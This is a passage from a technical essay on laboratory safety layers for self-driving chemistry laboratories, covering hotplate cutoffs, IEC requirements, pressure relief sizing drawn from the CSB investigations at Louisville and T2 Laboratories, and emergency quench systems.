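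In a 2017 survey of safety professionals, 21 of the 25 respondents knew of hotplate failures, and they reported 40 in total. In 19 of these the plate heated out of control, and in 13 it started heating spontaneously. At least one of the plates was less than three months old. The survey cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many hotplates the respondents' institutions had, and people with a fire to report were probably more likely to answer.

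### A switch that fails closed

Older hotplates controlled the heater with a mechanical switch or a bimetallic strip. Many newer ones use a triac, a semiconductor switch on the circuit board, which is cheap and less likely to spark. A microprocessor compares the measured temperature with the setting and signals the triac to pass more or less mains power to the heating element.

Triacs commonly fail as a short circuit (called "failing closed"). The triac then conducts regardless of its control signal, and the plate heats to its maximum. Turning the heat control to "off" changes only the signal, so it does not stop the heating. North Dakota State University's *Safety Flash* (2022), issued with a list of hotplates that its laboratories must stop using, notes that "off" does not disconnect the heating element on four Corning models and the Fisher Isotemp.

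If a hotplate's switch is stuck on, the plate could overheat even when a self-driving laboratory's optimizer proposes a harmless 60 °C, the checking software approves it and the microprocessor sends the right signal. UC San Diego's *Heating Reactions* gives hotplate temperatures of up to 500 °C. The software might well detect the overheating, but a new set point would go to the same failed switch. An emergency stop that works by sending the hotplate a command would have the same problem.

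If a hotplate's own switch fails to cut the power, somebody has to unplug it or use a second switch in the supply. Pickel and colleagues recommend a switched outlet for hotplates in sealed glove boxes and fume hoods, where people often cannot reach the plug. The plug is often out of reach in automated enclosures too.

### A probe in the air

Many hotplates measure temperature with a probe in the flask or the oil bath around it. If the probe slips out, it measures the air instead. With a set point of 80 °C and a reading of 25 °C, the controller applies full power and keeps applying it because the reading hardly rises. The reading also stays too low to trigger a high-temperature alarm that uses the same probe.

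A damaged probe can do the same. Texas Tech University's *Safety Issues of Hotplate Heating Controls* describes a thermocouple malfunction that overheated an oil bath until the container broke and the oil caught fire.

Software has a better chance of handling this fault because the switch still works. The software could turn off the heater if ten minutes of full power produced no rise in temperature. Some hotplates have a similar function built in. Ohaus models shut off the heating if the probe is not in the liquid, according to Toreki, whose company sells them. A probe that has slipped only halfway out is harder to detect because it still warms up a little. Robots may make the fault more common. A chemist who clamps a probe can see where it ends up, but a robot that changes flasks 20 times a day could misplace the probe each time without detecting the error.

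### How the cutoff works

An independent temperature cutoff protects against both a misplaced controller probe and a failed triac. Suppose a flask should stay at 80 °C and a technician has set the cutoff to 100 °C. The cutoff has its own sensor, so it still gets a true reading when the controller's probe is hanging in the air. When that reading passes 100 °C, the cutoff opens its own contact in the power line, which cuts power to the heater even if the triac has failed closed. A safety circuit that worked by switching off the triac could not stop the heater in that case.

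The cutoff then latches, so its contact stays open until a person resets it. Without a latch, the contact would close again as the flask cooled, and a failed triac would reheat the flask to 100 °C repeatedly until morning. The latch also makes it likely that someone will look at the equipment before the next run.

The second sensor needs its own mounting, because one knock can dislodge two probes on the same clamp. Bolting it to the plate is more secure, but the plate is hotter than the flask. If the plate has to reach 130 °C to keep the flask at 80 °C, the cutoff must be set above 130 °C. After a fault, the flask could then slowly warm almost to that limit without tripping the cutoff. A sensor in the oil bath allows a tighter limit, as long as it stays in the oil.

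Manufacturers limit temperature in three main ways:

| Type | Who or what sets the limit | After it acts | Can software change the limit remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal fuse | The manufacturer, permanently | Someone replaces the fuse | No |
| Adjustable limiter | A person, at the device | Someone resets it | No, if the adjustment is purely mechanical |
| Limit in firmware | A menu or a command | Depends on the program | Yes, if the device accepts the setting, or new firmware, over its data connection |

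A thermal fuse is the hardest cutoff to tamper with, but it usually protects the equipment rather than the chemistry, because users won't change a fuse for every recipe. A fixed limiter has a similar drawback. 3B Scientific sells a Lauda circulator, which heats and pumps the liquid in a bath, with excess-temperature protection fixed at 95 °C. That limit suits a water bath but is too high for a mixture that decomposes at 70 °C.

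A laboratory can adjust firmware limits for each campaign, which makes them convenient but a poor last layer of safety. A firmware limit that acts through the triac also cannot stop a plate from heating if the triac has failed. Some devices have both kinds of limit. The manual for one PolyScience circulator has separate instructions for a "Safety Set" point and a "Software High Limit". These names do not establish which limit has its own sensor and contact, so a laboratory should ask the manufacturer and then try to change each limit over the network.

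### What the standards require

IEC 61010-2-010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these heaters, requires an over-temperature cutoff wherever a single fault in the temperature control, heater, cooling or stirrer could cause a hazard by overheating the equipment or the materials in it (IEC, 2005). The cutoff must not reset itself, and its sensor and disconnecting device must both be separate from the temperature control system. If the limit is adjustable, changing it must require a tool. On ordinary single-phase equipment, a cutoff that breaks only one conductor must break the opposite conductor from the one the temperature control breaks.

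Where practicable, users must also be able to check that the cutoff works, and the instructions must specify how and how often. For an adjustable device, the suggested check is to set its limit below the controlled temperature and see whether the heater shuts off. The check takes a minute or two and makes the cutoff auditable in the sense used in layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA).

In the manufacturer's test, a resettable cutoff must operate correctly ten times in a row. A device that fails a quarter of the time would still pass about 6% of such tests, since $0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$. Real cutoffs are presumably far more reliable, but the test alone cannot justify the low probability of failure on demand that a LOPA needs.

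The third edition of *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use* (IEC, 2014) added requirements for over-temperature devices, and the current fourth edition (IEC, 2019) clarified parts of the clause on cutoffs. Firmware may get more attention in future, because a draft amendment to the parent standard (IEC, 2025) explicitly counts it as software, defines a "safety function" and adds references to standards for safety-related control systems. European publication is due in March 2027, and the text may still change.

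The current edition of the German standard DIN 12876, *Electrical laboratory devices* (2025), sets out definitions, classes, markings and performance tests for laboratory circulators and baths. It excludes hotplates and leaves safety requirements to the German version of the IEC series. Product descriptions that predate this edition use DIN 12876 safety classes. Heidolph describes a circulating bath as suitable for Class I, non-flammable fluids, while a DirectIndustry listing assigns Class III/FL to baths that have over-temperature and low-level protection and can hold flammable fluids. The class refers to the liquid in the bath, so a Class III/FL label does not show that the bath is safe for the reaction in the flask.

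Despite IEC's rules, hotplates without a separate cutoff were still on sale when Pickel and colleagues wrote in 2019. One possible reason is that a hotplate's maximum temperature is also a normal working temperature, so a manufacturer could argue that a failed triac creates no new hazard. In 2016, the panel responsible for the American version of the standard received a request to require a mechanical switch that disconnects the heater when the control is at "off". The committee considered the request in 2017 and took no action because it believed the standard already dealt with the hazard. The switch would have prevented fires like the one at Oak Ridge, but it would not have helped if a plate overheated during an experiment.

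Hotplate instructions tell users to unplug the plate when it is not in use, and Fisher Scientific warns owners of its Isotemp Advanced plates not to leave them running unattended. A laboratory cannot follow that warning if it runs heated experiments overnight without staff. The University of Pennsylvania allows unattended heating only on equipment with independent control circuits and safety set points, and this seems the right minimum for a self-driving laboratory.

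### When the reaction supplies the heat

A cutoff removes only the heat that comes from the heater. Suppose a flask of reacting mixture loses 0.2 W for each degree it is above room temperature, which is 20 °C. At 80 °C, the reaction produces 10 W and the flask loses 12 W, so the hotplate has to supply only 2 W to hold that temperature.

If the triac then fails, the flask warms to 100 °C, where the cutoff opens as designed. By the usual rule of thumb, the reaction at that temperature produces 40 W, but the flask loses only 16 W. Even if the plate cooled instantly, the mixture would keep warming by 3.6 °C a minute. At 110 °C it would warm by more than 9 °C a minute, if little of the reagent had been used up.

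Above about 83 °C, the reaction in this flask produces heat faster than the flask loses it. To prevent a runaway, a cutoff would have to act below that temperature, which leaves at most three degrees above the set point. Above about 83 °C, the flask needs cooling or a quench.

The stirrer and the coolant have to keep running after the cutoff trips, so they need a power supply separate from the heater's. On a stirring hotplate, a cutoff at the wall outlet would stop the stirrer too.

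### Choosing the setting

The cutoff has to be high enough to ignore normal variation and low enough to act before the danger. If $T_{\text{opt}}$ is the highest temperature the optimizer may propose, the setting $T_{\text{cut}}$ should satisfy

$$T_{\text{opt}} + o + e \;<\; T_{\text{cut}} \;<\; T_{\text{danger}} - r - e.$$

Here $o$ is the normal overshoot, $e$ is an allowance for sensor error, and $r$ is how far the temperature keeps rising after the heater goes off, because a hot plate continues to warm the flask. With an optimizer limit of 80 °C, an overshoot of 6 degrees and an allowance of 3, the cutoff has to be above 89 °C. If the mixture becomes dangerous at 120 °C and the later rise is 15 degrees, the cutoff has to be below 102 °C with the same allowance. A setting of 95 °C leaves a margin of at least 6 degrees on either side.

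If someone raises the optimizer's limit to 95 °C, no cutoff setting works, because it would have to be both above 104 °C and below 102 °C. The laboratory should therefore choose the cutoff first, based on the danger point, and then fit the optimizer's range below it. The flask in the previous example has no workable cutoff because its danger point is only three degrees above the set point, so it needs a smaller or more dilute batch.

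A cutoff set too close to the optimizer's temperature limit will stop runs needlessly. Suppose the temperature at the cutoff's sensor peaks on average 3 degrees above the set point, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the peaks follow a normal distribution, a cutoff 5 degrees above the set point would stop about 16% of runs at the top temperature. A night of 12 such runs would have only about a one-in-eight chance of finishing without a trip. A margin of 9 degrees would raise that chance to about 98%. Because the cutoff latches, a false trip at 11 p.m. halts the campaign until somebody arrives in the morning. Losses are greatest in campaigns whose best yields lie at the temperature limit.

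If the cutoff trips and the software records the interrupted run as a low yield, the optimizer will wrongly avoid high temperatures, much as the droplet campaign described earlier avoided ethanol after one failed experiment. The software should mark the result as missing instead.

When the cutoff trips often, staff are tempted to raise it. IEC treats an incorrect setting as a separate fault and tests for other faults with the cutoff set correctly. A heater that meets the standard can therefore still overheat if its triac fails while the cutoff is at 250 °C from an earlier project. Lowering the optimizer's maximum by four degrees stops the false trips just as well without changing the cutoff.

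## Two reactors whose pressure relief was not enough

Once a reaction makes heat faster than its vessel loses it, switching off the heater no longer helps, and in a closed vessel the pressure rises until something opens or breaks. A relief device is meant to open first. The pressure in the vessel operates it directly, so it needs no sensor, power supply or software, and an optimizer's mistake cannot switch it off. That makes relief a strong candidate for the last layer of protection in a self-driving laboratory. But someone has to choose the size of the opening and the pressure at which it opens in advance. At two American chemical plants, in 2007 and 2024, those choices were wrong, and six people died.

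### Valves and discs

A relief valve is a plug that a spring holds against an opening. If the opening is one square inch and the spring pushes with 75 pounds of force, the valve opens when the pressure inside exceeds 75 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (75 psig, or about 5 bar). It closes again when the pressure falls. A bursting disc is a thin sheet, usually of metal, that tears at a set pressure and stays open.

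HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* compares relief valves with bursting discs. A relief valve takes from a few tenths of a second to more than a second to open, and it can leak slightly or clog. A bursting disc opens within milliseconds, does not leak and is less likely to clog. But it cannot close again, so the vessel may go on emptying after the danger has passed. A disc also bursts at a higher pressure when it is colder. A disc chosen for a hot process may therefore stay intact above the vessel's design pressure if the vessel is cold. If an optimizer runs one experiment at 30 °C and the next at 150 °C, the same disc will burst at a higher pressure in the first experiment than in the second.

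Some plants put a disc in front of a relief valve to keep sticky material away from it. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, by Gyenes and Carson, describes a plastics plant in Georgia where the relief valves had no such disc. In 2001, foaming plastic filled a waste tank there, pushed into its normal and emergency vents, and hardened. Gas built up inside, and when three operators began to unbolt the tank's cover, it blew off and killed them.

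### How large the opening has to be

A relief device brings the pressure down only if it lets material out faster than the reaction makes gas or vapour. The basic sizing formula is

$$A = \frac{W}{G},$$

where $A$ is the area of the opening, $W$ is the mass that has to leave each second, and $G$ is the mass that can flow through each unit of area per second. The difficulty lies in finding $W$ and $G$ for a runaway reaction.

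Suppose 1,000 kg of a mixture boils at the pressure at which the relief device opens, and the reaction at that temperature produces 500 W/kg. Each kilogram of vapour carries away 400 kJ, so 1.25 kg must leave every second to keep the temperature steady. If the device opened at a higher pressure, the mixture would have to get hotter before it boiled. With a boiling point 30 °C higher, the reaction would run about eight times as fast by the usual rule of thumb, and 10 kg of vapour would have to leave every second. The opening would have to be much larger, though not eight times as large, because vapour is denser at higher pressure. A device with a low set pressure therefore opens while the reaction is still slow.

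Other reactions produce a permanent gas such as carbon dioxide. The relief opening then has to vent gas as fast as the reaction makes it at its peak, and boiling may not hold the temperature down.

Foam makes both cases worse. When the device opens, the pressure drops and bubbles form throughout the liquid, as they do in a fizzy drink when someone opens the bottle. The liquid swells until it reaches the vent, and a mixture of gas and liquid flows out. Take a foam that is 80% liquid by volume, which is roughly 100 times as dense as carbon dioxide at the pressures in question. Under the same pressure difference, it flows about a tenth as fast as the gas would, and only a fifth of what comes out is gas. The vent removes gas at about a fiftieth of the rate it could manage without the liquid. (This is a rough estimate that ignores the bubbles forming inside the vent pipe. The escaping liquid also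 takes reagent with it, which helps.)

*Pressure Relief and Two-Phase Flow* (Selmer-Olsen, 1992) pointed out that engineers traditionally sized relief systems for vapour alone. Such systems are too small if a mixture of vapour and liquid comes out. According to the textbook's *Chapter 10. Relief Sizing*, the pressure normally keeps rising for a while after a device that vents a mixture opens. The designer therefore has to leave some room between the set pressure and the pressure the vessel can withstand.

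HSE lists twelve methods for sizing pressure relief and advises designers to use several and check whether they agree. It says that obtaining accurate data on the mixture is one of the biggest problems. The accepted practice combines detailed analysis with experiments that measure how fast the mixture heats up and how much gas it produces. But no method can account for a reaction the designer does not know about, and several methods can agree and still be wrong if they all assume the wrong reaction.

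### A stuck valve in Louisville

The Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Louisville, Kentucky, made caramel colouring for food by heating sugar syrup with small amounts of other ingredients. Its Reactor 6 was a 2,500-gallon (9,500-litre) steel vessel rated for 75 psig at 179 °C. During a normal batch, a vent valve let out water vapour and carbon dioxide, and the evaporation helped cool the mixture. A separate emergency pipe held a 4-inch bursting disc followed by a relief valve, both set at 75 psig.

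On November 12, 2024, the vent valve stuck shut. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, reconstructed the next 18 minutes in CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 p.m. | The vent valve closes without a command |
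| 2:40 | The controller orders the valve to open fully, but it stays shut |
| 2:47 | The temperature passes its set point of 149 °C, and the controller shuts off the steam |
| 2:48 | Cooling water starts to flow |
| 2:54 | A technician fails to open the valve with a wrench; the pressure reaches 75 psig and the relief system opens |
| 2:56 | The temperature passes 179 °C |
| 2:57 | The reactor bursts |

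The last readings were 237 psig and 196 °C. The blast brought down the control room, 40 feet (12 metres) from the reactor, and killed two of the six people inside. The reactor's shell, which weighed about 2,000 pounds, flew 245 feet and came to rest against a house.

The controller kept heating the mixture for eight minutes after the valve closed because the temperature was still below its set point. By then the pressure was 34 psig, almost three times the intended 12. A high-pressure trip would have cut the steam sooner. It might not have prevented the explosion, since the CSB concludes only that the extra steam may have helped the reaction accelerate.

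The plant also had no record of the valve's actual position, so a checking program like RABIT would have needed a position sensor to find the fault directly. The valve had springs that should have opened it if the compressed air failed, but even this safe default did not work that day. Investigators never learned why, partly because they could not find the component that controlled the air.

The relief system, by contrast, seems to have worked as designed. The disc burst, the valve opened and the pressure fell briefly, but then the reaction raised the pressure faster than the system could relieve it.

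### What the calorimeter showed

To find out what had happened in the reactor, the CSB had a laboratory heat the same ingredients in an adiabatic calorimeter. This instrument warms a small sealed sample in steps and pauses after each step to detect whether the sample is heating itself. If it is, the instrument keeps the surroundings at the sample's temperature, so almost no heat escapes, and records temperature and pressure until the reaction ends.

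The largest release of heat began at 117 °C, 32 degrees below the plant's normal temperature for this stage of the batch. It warmed the sample by 158 °C and raised the pressure to 1,509 psig, twenty times the reactor's rating. After the sample cooled to room temperature, 391 psig remained, mostly from carbon dioxide. A second type of calorimeter gave a similar result for the sugar syrup alone, so the sugar was the ingredient that decomposed.

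The batch contained the right materials in normal quantities, and the plant had made the same product in Reactor 6 at least four times during the previous month. The sugar decomposed a little in every batch, but the open vent kept the reaction slow. An optimizer using data from those batches would have had good reason to classify 149 °C as safe.

The CSB then commissioned a study of how much relief the reactor would have needed. The relief valve had an opening of 4.19 square inches. To meet the pressure-vessel code, it would have needed an opening of at least 16.74 square inches, about four times as large, and wider pipes behind it.

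The study also found that the plant could have prevented the rupture by removing the valve, which cut the relief opening to a third. The 4-inch disc in front of the valve had an area of 12.56 square inches, which would have been enough on its own to prevent the rupture, although a valve would have needed a larger area to comply with the code. The advantage of putting a valve behind a disc is that the valve can close again after a minor upset.

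Routine maintenance would probably not have revealed that the relief valve was too small. Technicians test a relief valve by raising the pressure until it opens, and no routine inspection checks whether a working valve is large enough for the chemistry. When investigators tested the identical valve from the neighbouring Reactor 5, it opened at 77 psig, which was within tolerance. By the criteria of layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the undersized valve may well have been independent, dependable and easy to audit, but it was not effective.

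### Knowledge that did not reach Reactor 6

The company had already seen a reaction like this in its own test results. In 2003, another vessel at the Louisville plant, which had no relief device, had burst and killed a worker. The safety reviews that followed led to calorimetry in 2012 on a different caramel colouring, Product 034, which the company considered its most hazardous. The sealed sample heated up sharply and produced a lot of gas. A consultant recommended larger relief valves for the reactors that made Product 034, and in 2013 the company installed them on Reactors 3 and 4.

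The investigation stopped there, and nobody identified which ingredient had decomposed or tested the other products. CSB believes that further tests could have identified the sugar, and that the company might then have realized that most of its recipes carried the same hazard. The supplier's safety data sheet contained no warning about decomposition, although another manufacturer's sheet for a similar syrup contained one.

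The manager who had led the tests left in 2017. By 2021, the plant was making Product 034 in Reactor 2, which still had its small valve. An engineer who had joined in 2020 designed the relief for Reactors 5 and 6 by copying Reactor 2's. The plant skipped a hazard analysis because the design was a copy, and it had no document explaining how the original valve was chosen.

HSE tells operators to document the basis of every relief design and to include it in their procedures for plant changes, so that a later change does not invalidate the design. The Louisville plant had a written policy for managing changes. It completed a review under that policy for the larger valve on Reactor 3, but did not carry out the step of adding the valve to its hazard study.

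Even copying the larger valves on Reactors 3 and 4 might not have given Reactor 6 enough pressure relief. Those valves had openings of 10.3 square inches, but Reactor 6 needed 16.74 square inches for its own recipe. A laboratory takes a similar risk when it tests one recipe and applies the result to a whole search space.

Gyenes and Carson describe two other companies that failed to use what they knew. At First Chemical in Mississippi, tests in 1996 showed that a nitrotoluene product should stay below 187 °C. The company added temperature limits and an interlock to its batch process, but not to a continuous process that handled the same chemical at the same site. In 2002, steam leaking through closed valves heated a column in the continuous process for days, and the column exploded. At Morton International in New Jersey, the research unit recommended in 1989 that the company collect the pressure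 data needed to size vents for a dye reactor. The production plant never collected the data, and the reactor exploded in 1998. Its bursting discs were too small for either of the two runaway reactions that the company could have foreseen.

### Safe limits with no alarm

The Louisville plant also had safe operating limits, values at which staff should protect themselves instead of trying to fix the problem. For Reactor 6, these were the vessel's ratings, 75 psig and 179 °C. The written procedure told staff to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if the pressure approached its limit and they could not control the reaction.

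The pressure reached the limit at 2:54:04, more than three and a half minutes before the explosion. No alarm sounded, because the plant had never set one up for these limits. The control screen had shown the reactor in red since 2:52, but the operators already knew something was wrong. The CSB found that key staff did not know the limits or what to do when the reactor passed them. They kept looking for the cause, and nobody pulled the fire alarm.

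The limits were also poorly chosen. The relief system opened at 75 psig, so an alarm at that pressure would have sounded only when the last layer of safety was already in use. It could still have saved lives by getting people out, but it would have come too late to save the reactor. The temperature limit was based on what the steel could withstand, not on the 131 °C at which the syrup began to decompose. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it copies its optimizer's upper temperature limit from the equipment manual.

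### One water supply in Jacksonville

T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic liquid, methylcyclopentadiene (MCPD), in a solvent called diglyme, releasing hydrogen and heat. Operators warmed the mixture to about 149 °C and switched off the heating. The heat of the reaction then kept raising the temperature, and operators started cooling at about 182 °C.

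On December 19, 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the cooling failed. At 1:23 p.m., an operator had someone call the two owners back to the plant. Ten minutes later, the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) identifies insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. Water came from the city supply through a single pipe and control valve into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and escaped as steam. A stuck valve, an open drain, a blocked pipe, a loss of compressed air or a faulty temperature reading could each have stopped the cooling, but investigators did not establish which happened. T2 kept a second supply of water on site, but the operator could not use it immediately. The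 company also ran cooling system parts until they broke, and the drain valve had already failed at least once.

Cooling controlled the reaction in normal operation and was also the only means of stopping a runaway. A LOPA of this plant could not count cooling as a safeguard, because its loss was the initiating event, so the only remaining safeguard was the relief device.

### The set pressure at T2

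T2's relief device was a 4-inch bursting disc set at 400 psig, on a reactor rated for 600 psig. Employees said that one of the owners, a chemical engineer, had sized the disc for the most hydrogen he expected during normal operation. The CSB found no evidence that anyone at the company had considered a runaway reaction when choosing it.

To see what a runaway would do, the investigators tested T2's recipe in 116 mL cells that held about 50 g of material. In a sealed cell, the intended reaction between sodium and MCPD sped up sharply at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C (390 °F), a much more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent, diglyme. The pressure rose at up to 32,000 psi per minute and burst the cell. Sodium and diglyme also burst a cell without MCPD, which suggested that the solvent was the source of the trouble. T2 normally ran this step only 22 °C below the temperature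 at which the solvent reaction began.

CSB concluded that once that reaction had started, a relief device of any size set at 400 psig was unlikely to save the reactor. At the highest rate in the tests, the pressure would rise from 400 psig to the reactor's rated 600 psig in less than 0.4 seconds. That is long enough for a bursting disc to open but too short for the vessel to empty. HSE's guidance on relief covers only cases where pressure rises over several seconds or longer.

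The same 4-inch disc would probably have prevented the disaster if T2 had set it at 75 psig. It would have burst during the intended reaction, and the MCPD and the solvent would have boiled off, carrying away heat and reagents before the solvent reaction could begin. T2 set it at 400 psig, so it did not open until the mixture was much hotter. This conclusion comes from calculations based on the test data, and the experiments only partly support it. In two open-cell tests, evaporation kept the pressure below 100 psig, but the mixture still exceeded 350 °C.

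A low burst pressure has disadvantages. HSE warns that a disc can fail early if its burst pressure is close to the normal operating pressure, which T2 held at 50 psig during this step. T2 had no documents explaining its choice of 400 psig, but it may have chosen that setting for the last step of the process, which used carbon monoxide under pressure in the same reactor. A self-driving laboratory has the same difficulty if it uses one disc for both a reaction at 20 psig and a later hydrogenation at 300 psig. The disc has to be set for the hydrogenation, and it may then open far too late for the other reaction.

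### One gap in knowledge, two failed safeguards

T2 developed its process much as an optimizer would. One of the owners, a chemist, ran about 110 batches in a one-litre glass reactor to work out the chemistry and find the best yield. He never saw an extreme release of heat, and the small reactor needed no cooling. The temperature never went above 193 °C, and the solvent reaction starts at 199 °C.

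Suppose an optimizer had run those 110 batches and learned a temperature limit from them. The limit would have been accurate for the one-litre reactor, where everything up to 193 °C was safe, but the data did not include the reaction six degrees higher. An engineer choosing a bursting disc from the same data would have known only about the hydrogen, and might well have chosen the disc that T2 did. If the cooling then failed, the optimizer's limit could not stop the temperature from rising, and the disc would open too late.

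This is a common-cause failure because the optimizer bound and the rupture disc depend on the same assumption about the chemistry, even though they share no wires, sensors or code. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) that multiplied their failure probabilities would wrongly treat them as independent.

Experiments that aim for a high yield are particularly likely to leave such gaps, and so are those chosen by an optimizer that scores experiments only on yield. The CSB gives the example of MFG Chemical in Georgia, which tested a new process on a small scale to maximize yield and reduce cost. The tests did not reveal that the mixture could also decompose and release a lot of heat. In 2004, the reaction in the first full-size batch ran away, and the toxic vapour sent 154 people to hospital.

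Small changes to a recipe can also take it outside the range that a relief design covers. In 2006, managers at Synthron in North Carolina increased a batch of acrylic polymer by about 12% to fill an order. They put nearly all the extra monomer into the first charge, and the maximum heat output rose to at least 2.3 times the normal level, according to Gyenes and Carson. Vapour escaped from the reactor and exploded. A limit on the amount of monomer present at the start could have caught the mistake, but a limit on batch size probably would not have, because the batch was only about 12% larger.

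Pressure relief still protects against many failures that defeat an optimizer's bound. If a software error sends a set point of 190 °C instead of 90 °C, a rupture disc still works, provided that its designer considered what the mixture does at 190 °C. The same is true if the computer freezes or the coolant pump seizes. A bound, however, can keep a mixture out of the vessel altogether, which no relief device can do. It is therefore worth having both, as long as nobody treats them as independent when the danger is an unknown reaction.

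A laboratory can reduce that danger by testing mixtures in a sealed calorimeter well above the temperatures the optimizer may propose, up to the highest temperature the mixtures could reach if the cooling failed. The tests should include the solvent, because at T2 it was the more dangerous reagent. Ten solvents and ten reagents make 100 pairs, which would take more than three months to test at one a day. A laboratory could shorten the list by starting with the most concentrated and most reactive combinations, or by removing solvents from the search space until someone has tested them. Either choice slows discovery, and the shortened list depends on a chemist's guess about which mixtures are most dangerous.

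Software could prevent the kind of forgetting that happened in Louisville. Every recipe in a self-driving laboratory passes through a program, which could block it unless the laboratory has calorimetry results for the mixture and a relief calculation for the vessel. Under such a rule, Product 034 could not have moved to Reactor 2 without a new calculation. The rule would make people look for unknown reactions, though it would not reveal them by itself, and the test results would still be available after the engineer who ordered them had left.

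### What changes at laboratory scale

Relief capacity is less of a problem in a laboratory than at industrial scale, because a small vessel needs only a small opening. If the area shrinks in proportion to the volume, the 16.74 square inches that Reactor 6 needed become a hole about 0.4 mm across for a 100 mL reactor, and ordinary quarter-inch tubing is far wider than that. Blockage is a bigger concern. A few drops of caramel or polymer can seal a narrow tube, and an unattended campaign may run dozens of batches before anyone looks at the vent.

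Small equipment can also be strong enough to contain a runaway without any relief. The wall thickness $t$ that a cylinder needs is roughly

$$t = \frac{P r}{\sigma},$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $r$ the radius and $\sigma$ the stress that the metal can safely bear. For the 1,509 psig in the Louisville tests and a typical value of 140 megapascals for steel, a tube 2 cm across needs walls less than 1 mm thick. A vessel 2 metres across would need walls of more than 7 cm. Containment works for unknown reactions only up to the pressure that the vessel can hold, but in a small steel reactor that pressure can be very high. It offers no help with glass, which many laboratory reactors are made of. The investigators who tested T2's recipe put their cells inside a stronger containment vessel, and a self-driving laboratory could do the same with its reactor.

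Small vessels also lose heat easily, which can hide a hazard that appears when the recipe is scaled up. T2's production reactor held about 9,300 times as much as the one-litre laboratory reactor. If the two had the same shape, the production reactor had only about a twentieth as much wall area per litre. Three of the first ten production batches, including the first, gave off unexpected heat. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating a batch to find the cause. A self-driving laboratory that passes an optimized recipe to a manufacturer should therefore include its calorimetry results.

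The discharge needs a safe place to go. At Louisville, the emergency pipe led to a catch tank and then a scrubber, which cleans the gas. A disc that vents hot solvent into an enclosure full of motors and heaters could start a fire, so a laboratory needs a pipe wide enough not to restrict the flow, leading to a catch vessel or a suitable extraction system.

Finally, running a reactor in an empty room protects people only if they stay out when something goes wrong. At both plants, the first signs of trouble brought people closer to the reactor. At Louisville, a technician was at the reactor with a wrench less than four minutes before it burst, and the T2 owner who died had been away from the plant when the cooling failed. A conscientious student who gets an overnight alert about rising pressure in a laboratory reactor may well run to the laboratory to save the experiment, so the alert should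 include an instruction to stay out.

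## Safety trips and emergency quench

A relief device opens only after the pressure has risen, and it protects the vessel by letting out part of the contents. A safety trip can act earlier, when the mixture is too hot but the vessel is not yet in danger, by stopping the feed and the heating. If the reaction would continue anyway, the trip also starts an emergency quench, which dilutes the mixture with something cold, adds an inhibitor, or empties the reactor into a tank. Unlike a bursting disc, a trip needs a sensor, logic and power to work.

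Engineers call this arrangement a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, logic and final elements (the valves and contactors that carry out the trip) that are separate from the basic control system and bring the process to a safe state.

Whether a reactor needs a quench as well as a feed trip depends on how much unreacted reagent is in the vessel. In the earlier 60 °C example, the 40% of reagent that had not yet reacted could warm the batch by 60 degrees, and closing the feed valve would not prevent that rise.

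### From the thermometer to the valve

Companies normally install a quench system without testing it on a full-scale runaway. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory came fairly close to such a test in experiments described by Snee and Cusco (2004) in *Pilot-Scale Evaluation of the Inhibition of Exothermic Runaway*. They let a 340-litre reactor run away three times, working from a control room 100 metres away, to see whether an inhibitor would stop the reaction.

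The reaction was the polymerization of styrene, with benzoyl peroxide to start it. In a calorimeter that let no heat escape, the mixture began to heat itself at 77 °C and ended at 260 °C. In the reactor, the protection worked as follows:

1. A platinum thermometer in the liquid sent its reading to a controller with a limit of 120 °C.
2. At 120 °C, the controller opened a valve to a vessel of inhibitor solution under nitrogen pressure.
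3. The nitrogen pushed the solution into the reactor in about 5 seconds.
4. If the temperature still reached 125 °C, a valve at the bottom would open and drop the contents into a 2,500-litre catch tank.
5. If the pressure reached 4 bar, the vent line would open into the same tank.

The inhibitor stopped the runaway in every trial, and the temperature peaked at about 122 °C. No step after the third was needed, so the trials did not test the dump valve or the vent.

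These reactors held all their styrene from the start. When a reagent is added gradually instead, the first step is to shut off the feed. Self-driving laboratories usually feed reagents with a syringe pump. The trip should cut the pump's power as well as close a valve in the line, because a pump that keeps pushing against a closed valve may burst the tubing.

A spring can close the feed valve when the power fails, but it is harder to choose what the quench valve should do. Every power cut ruins a batch if the valve opens on loss of power, but a valve that needs power to open may stay shut in the same power cut that stopped the coolant. Rowe, in *Polymerisation Reaction Inhibition*, asks for an uninterruptible supply and duplicated sensors, all independent of the normal controls. HSE's *Quench Systems* extends the requirement to any utility the quench depends on.

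In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), injection and dumping can count as two layers only if each has its own thermometer.

### Dilute, inhibit or dump

HSE's *Designing and operating safe chemical reaction processes* (2000) treats the choice of protection as selecting a process's "basis of safety". Rowe worked through the choices for one industrial reactor, a 36 m³ vessel that held 17.3 tonnes of polymerizing styrene. Rowe assumed that the reactor was started with ten times the proper amount of initiator and that the condenser, which normally removes the heat, was shut off. At 150 °C the mixture would then produce 1,122 W/kg, or about 19 MW, while the condenser could remove only 1 MW even if it were working.

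| Method | What this reactor would need | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Cold dilution | 14.1 tonnes of ethylene glycol at 0 °C | Room in the vessel, a compatible liquid, good mixing |
| Inhibitor | About 1 tonne of solution, injected in 1.2 seconds | A known inhibitor for this chemistry, very good mixing |
| Dumping | A second vessel that already holds the cold diluent | An unblocked outlet, a fast valve, a vented tank |

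For cold dilution the main difficulty is bulk. If the diluent and the mixture have the same heat capacity, the mass of diluent needed for each kilogram of mixture is

$$\frac{m_q}{m} = \frac{T - T_f}{T_f - T_q},$$

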